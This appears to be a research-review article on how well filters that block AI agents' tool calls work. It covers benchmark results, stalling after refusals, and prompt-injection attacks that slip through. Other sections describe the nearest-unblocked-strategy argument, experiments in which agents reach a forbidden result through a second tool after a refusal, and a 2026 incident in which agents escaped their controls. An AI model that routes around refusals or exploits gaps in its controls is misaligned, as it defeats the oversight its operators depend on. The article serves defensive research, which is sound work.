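The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42. The cancellation check was never wrong, and it was the only check whose removal lowered success. The researchers conclude that it produced almost all of the gain, although success fell by only 2 points without it. The passenger check also made no mistakes but seems to have lowered success slightly, so a correct block doesn't necessarily help the agent finish its task. However, differences this small could be noise.

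In one task, the agent failed all five attempts because it kept running into the same refusal and never found a plan the checks allowed. With GPT-5.2, the agent did worse on three tasks after the checks blocked an action.

The checks did not improve success on eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without them and 37 of 64 with them. The retail tools already reject forbidden changes and return an error, so there was little undetected damage to prevent. One of the added checks also had a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

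The researchers wrote the checks from the airline's policy and tested them on one set of tasks, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. Some of the gain may also come from telling the agent why it was blocked rather than from the block itself.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

Sankar and colleagues tested how much it matters whether a blocked agent gets a reason for the block. They ran five of Alibaba's Qwen models on τ²-Bench with their LeanGuard filter. In one version, a blocked agent received only a notice that its call hadn't run. In the other, it also received the rule it had violated and a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

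| | No filter | Refusal only | Refusal with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions blocked | – | 620 | 526 |
| Blocked actions later carried out within the rules | – | 34 | 48 |

The agents repeated themselves less when they knew why an action was blocked. They later carried out only 9 per cent of the blocked actions, up from 5.5 per cent, but many of the blocked actions were forbidden under any circumstances.

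Unlike in the airline experiment, the filter didn't raise overall success. One likely reason is that there was less room for improvement, since the researchers found forbidden calls that changed data in only 28 of 1,390 runs without a filter.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a filter that, after blocking a call, suggests an exact call the rules would allow. With other filters, the most common failure was stalling, in which the agent repeats a blocked call or tries other forbidden ones until its budget runs out. One of those filters explained its refusals, but its judge had no record of the calls it had already blocked. Agents often repeated the same call and received the same explanation.

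Sankar and colleagues also tried to compute corrections automatically. When they replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, their software found a permitted correction for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the customer's original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the replay doesn't measure how many more tasks the agents would have completed with them.

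### Two systems that look the same without a filter

Companies often test a filter on recorded runs, as Mondl and colleagues did with their Cedar rules. Ray proves that recordings made without a filter can't in general show how well the filter will work, because they don't include what the agent does after it is blocked.

The proof compares two systems in which an agent makes two proposals. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose each system runs 100 times and 10 of the first proposals are violations. If the filter allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless, so the two systems' recordings look alike. All the proposals also look the same to the filter, so it can't pick out the 10 violations.

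After a block, the agent in system A always makes a harmless second proposal, while the agent in system B proposes a new violation in 30 of 100 runs. A filter that must prevent every violation has to block all 100 first proposals in each system, including 90 harmless ones. It can then allow everything in system A, but in system B it also has to block all 100 second proposals, 70 of them harmless. Preventing every violation therefore requires 90 false blocks in system A and 160 in system B, a difference nobody could have predicted from the recordings.

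A second example in the paper shows how a recording can make a filter look better than it is. Out of 100 first proposals from the agent, a judge rates 40 as high risk, and 32 of those are violations. It rates the other 60 as low risk, and 12 of those are violations. If the filter allows the proposal, the run ends. If it blocks the proposal, the agent makes one more, which the judge always rates as low risk. After a blocked high-risk proposal, this second one is a violation 60 per cent of the time.

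On a recording, a filter that blocks high-risk proposals seems to reduce the number of unsafe runs from 44 to 12. In use, the 40 blocked agents try again, and 24 of them get a violation past the filter:

| Filter | Unsafe runs out of 100 | Harmless proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 44 | 0 |
| blocks high-risk proposals | 36 | 8 |
| also blocks the next proposal after a high-risk one | 12 | 24 |

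The third filter does better because it keeps a record of what it has blocked. A filter made of fixed rules can also do this by storing one flag, but a filter that records only completed actions can't.

### Ray's reruns

Ray also ran a small Qwen agent on AgentDojo's tasks with hidden instructions, for 949 episodes per condition. Both filters were model judges rather than fixed rules, but an agent can react to a block from either kind.

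| Filter | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| lighter | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |
| stricter | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |

The stricter filter clearly reduced attacks, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. On the office tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without a filter, it blocked 85 per cent of calls, and the share of completed tasks fell from 26.4 to 16.3 per cent. The lighter filter's effect on attacks could be due to chance. A third judge, Gemma-2-9B, rated instructions comparatively well in Ray's separate test, but it made no clear difference to attacks on the banking and Slack tasks at any of three thresholds.

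To test whether the filters also caused some attacks to succeed, Ray reran the 389 episodes from the three groups of tasks where attacks could succeed, and compared each episode with and without a filter. With the stricter filter, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. With the lighter filter, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray's explanation is that a block can lead the agent to take different actions, and another step of the attack then succeeds.

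Some of these cases may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any filter, 45 attacks succeeded on these episodes in the first experiment and 38 in the second, with the same agent. The 5 cases under the stricter filter are therefore weak evidence by themselves that a filter can cause an attack. But the lighter filter's blocks can't be counted as prevented attacks, because 29 and 22 are so close.

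### The nearest unblocked strategy

The agents in these tests were mostly small models that made mistakes or followed an attacker's text. An older argument in AI safety concerns an agent that deliberately pursues a goal that the rules obstruct. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. If someone forbids the agent's best plan, its next-best plan will probably be a very similar one that the rules don't mention.

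*Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. It starts by telling jokes and taking out the rubbish, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. Each correction its programmers make removes one plan but leaves the goal in place. When they penalise heroin, it turns to cocaine. When they penalise all known drugs, it starts to research a new one. When they rule out giving people drugs by force, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take them.

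The argument was originally about penalties inside an AI's own goal. It applies to filters as well, because a filter also removes options without changing what the agent is trying to achieve. It depends on three premises:

- The agent chooses actions for their results, or searches for them in some other way that can turn up a similar action when one is blocked.
- There are too many possible actions for anyone to list all the similar ones. In noughts and crosses, a programmer can check every square. In a bank or a computer network, nobody can check every route to the same result.
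- The programmers can't state exactly what they value. A chess program doesn't need endless corrections, because the rules define what counts as winning.

Businesses often do the same when a law bans a profitable practice, switching to one that barely complies. A reader's comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes an early case from AI. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko played a naval war game whose rules changed several times to exclude its strategy, and each time it found a similar one that was still legal.

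The same essay suggests that an agent could learn the general rule behind a series of prohibitions. In its example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and so on. The robot could learn what the prohibitions have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Another comment objects that this works only if the intended rule is simpler than the unintended ones, which isn't always true. The agent also has to do the learning, because a filter made of fixed rules can't.

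### Does the argument defeat filters?

The argument is strongest against a denylist, because an allowlist also blocks the similar plan unless someone has listed it. Arbital draws the same conclusion and recommends that an AI work within categories of approved strategies.

This protection can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. Sankar and colleagues tested a deny-by-default version of LeanGuard that let agents read a customer's records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent. On the ordinary telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, it stayed at about 75 per cent.

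An allowlist also can't block attacks through channels it doesn't check. LeanGuard checks tool calls but not the agent's replies. Attacks that did their harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2 per cent of customer-service and travel episodes, compared with 41.0 per cent without the filter.

Narrow tools help because they leave an agent fewer other ways to reach a blocked result. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) gave nine models tasks in which a company's policy forbade a certain result, such as sharing customer data with a vendor. The software refused the agent's first call, but no rule covered a second tool that could produce the same result. When the researchers removed the second tool, no agent reached the forbidden result. A company can get a similar effect without removing tools by writing the rule about the result, so that it covers every tool that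 can produce it, but this requires a complete list of those tools.

The same experiment tests the first premise, because the agents could have kept pursuing the user's goal after the refusal. When a second tool was available, they used it to reach the forbidden result in only 3 to 30 per cent of runs, depending on the model. They used it more often, in 17 to 67 per cent of runs, when the first call had failed for a technical reason and switching tools was the right thing to do. So these models responded to the prohibition, and they often stopped.

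That restraint often failed when a refusal came with the kind of advice developers add to error messages to help agents recover from a broken tool. Seven of the nine models then reached the forbidden result in 46 to 100 per cent of runs, and the severity of the harm made little difference. Developers therefore have to keep hints about how to satisfy a rule, like the ones in LeanGuard, separate from advice on how to finish the task by other means.

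Lian and colleagues also tested a remedy on four of the models. Removing the advice from refusals cut violations in high-risk cases from 63 to 18 per cent. When the software also kept a record of the results it had refused, as in Ray's example, and blocked further attempts to reach them, violations fell to zero. Agents still recovered from 82 per cent of technical faults, compared with 83 per cent without the remedy.

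An agent that isn't pursuing the forbidden result has no reason to look for another way to reach it, so the filter only has to catch the agent's mistakes. The airline agent was probably close to this case. If an attacker's instructions have taken over an agent, or it has acquired a harmful goal in training, it may be able to use any gap in the rules to cause the harm, and a more capable agent is likely to find more gaps.

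### Incomplete coverage and capable agents

The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, described in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, shows how much incomplete filter coverage matters when agents are capable.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the controls in such incidents failed because they didn't apply established security principles to everything the agents could reach, including shared services. Some people conclude from these incidents that no external control will hold a sufficiently capable agent, but on the paper's view they show only that the controls were poorly implemented.

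The reply is reasonable, since the failure of a barrier with a known gap is little evidence about a barrier without one. But it is easy to make after any failure, because an agent that escapes must have found something the controls didn't cover. In practice, engineers need to find the gaps before the agents do, which the paper concedes is difficult, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

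Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI plans to strengthen network and access protections, monitor the models' written reasoning, and do more to align the models during training. Better alignment would make an agent less likely to look for a way around a block, and monitoring could reveal that it was looking before it found one.
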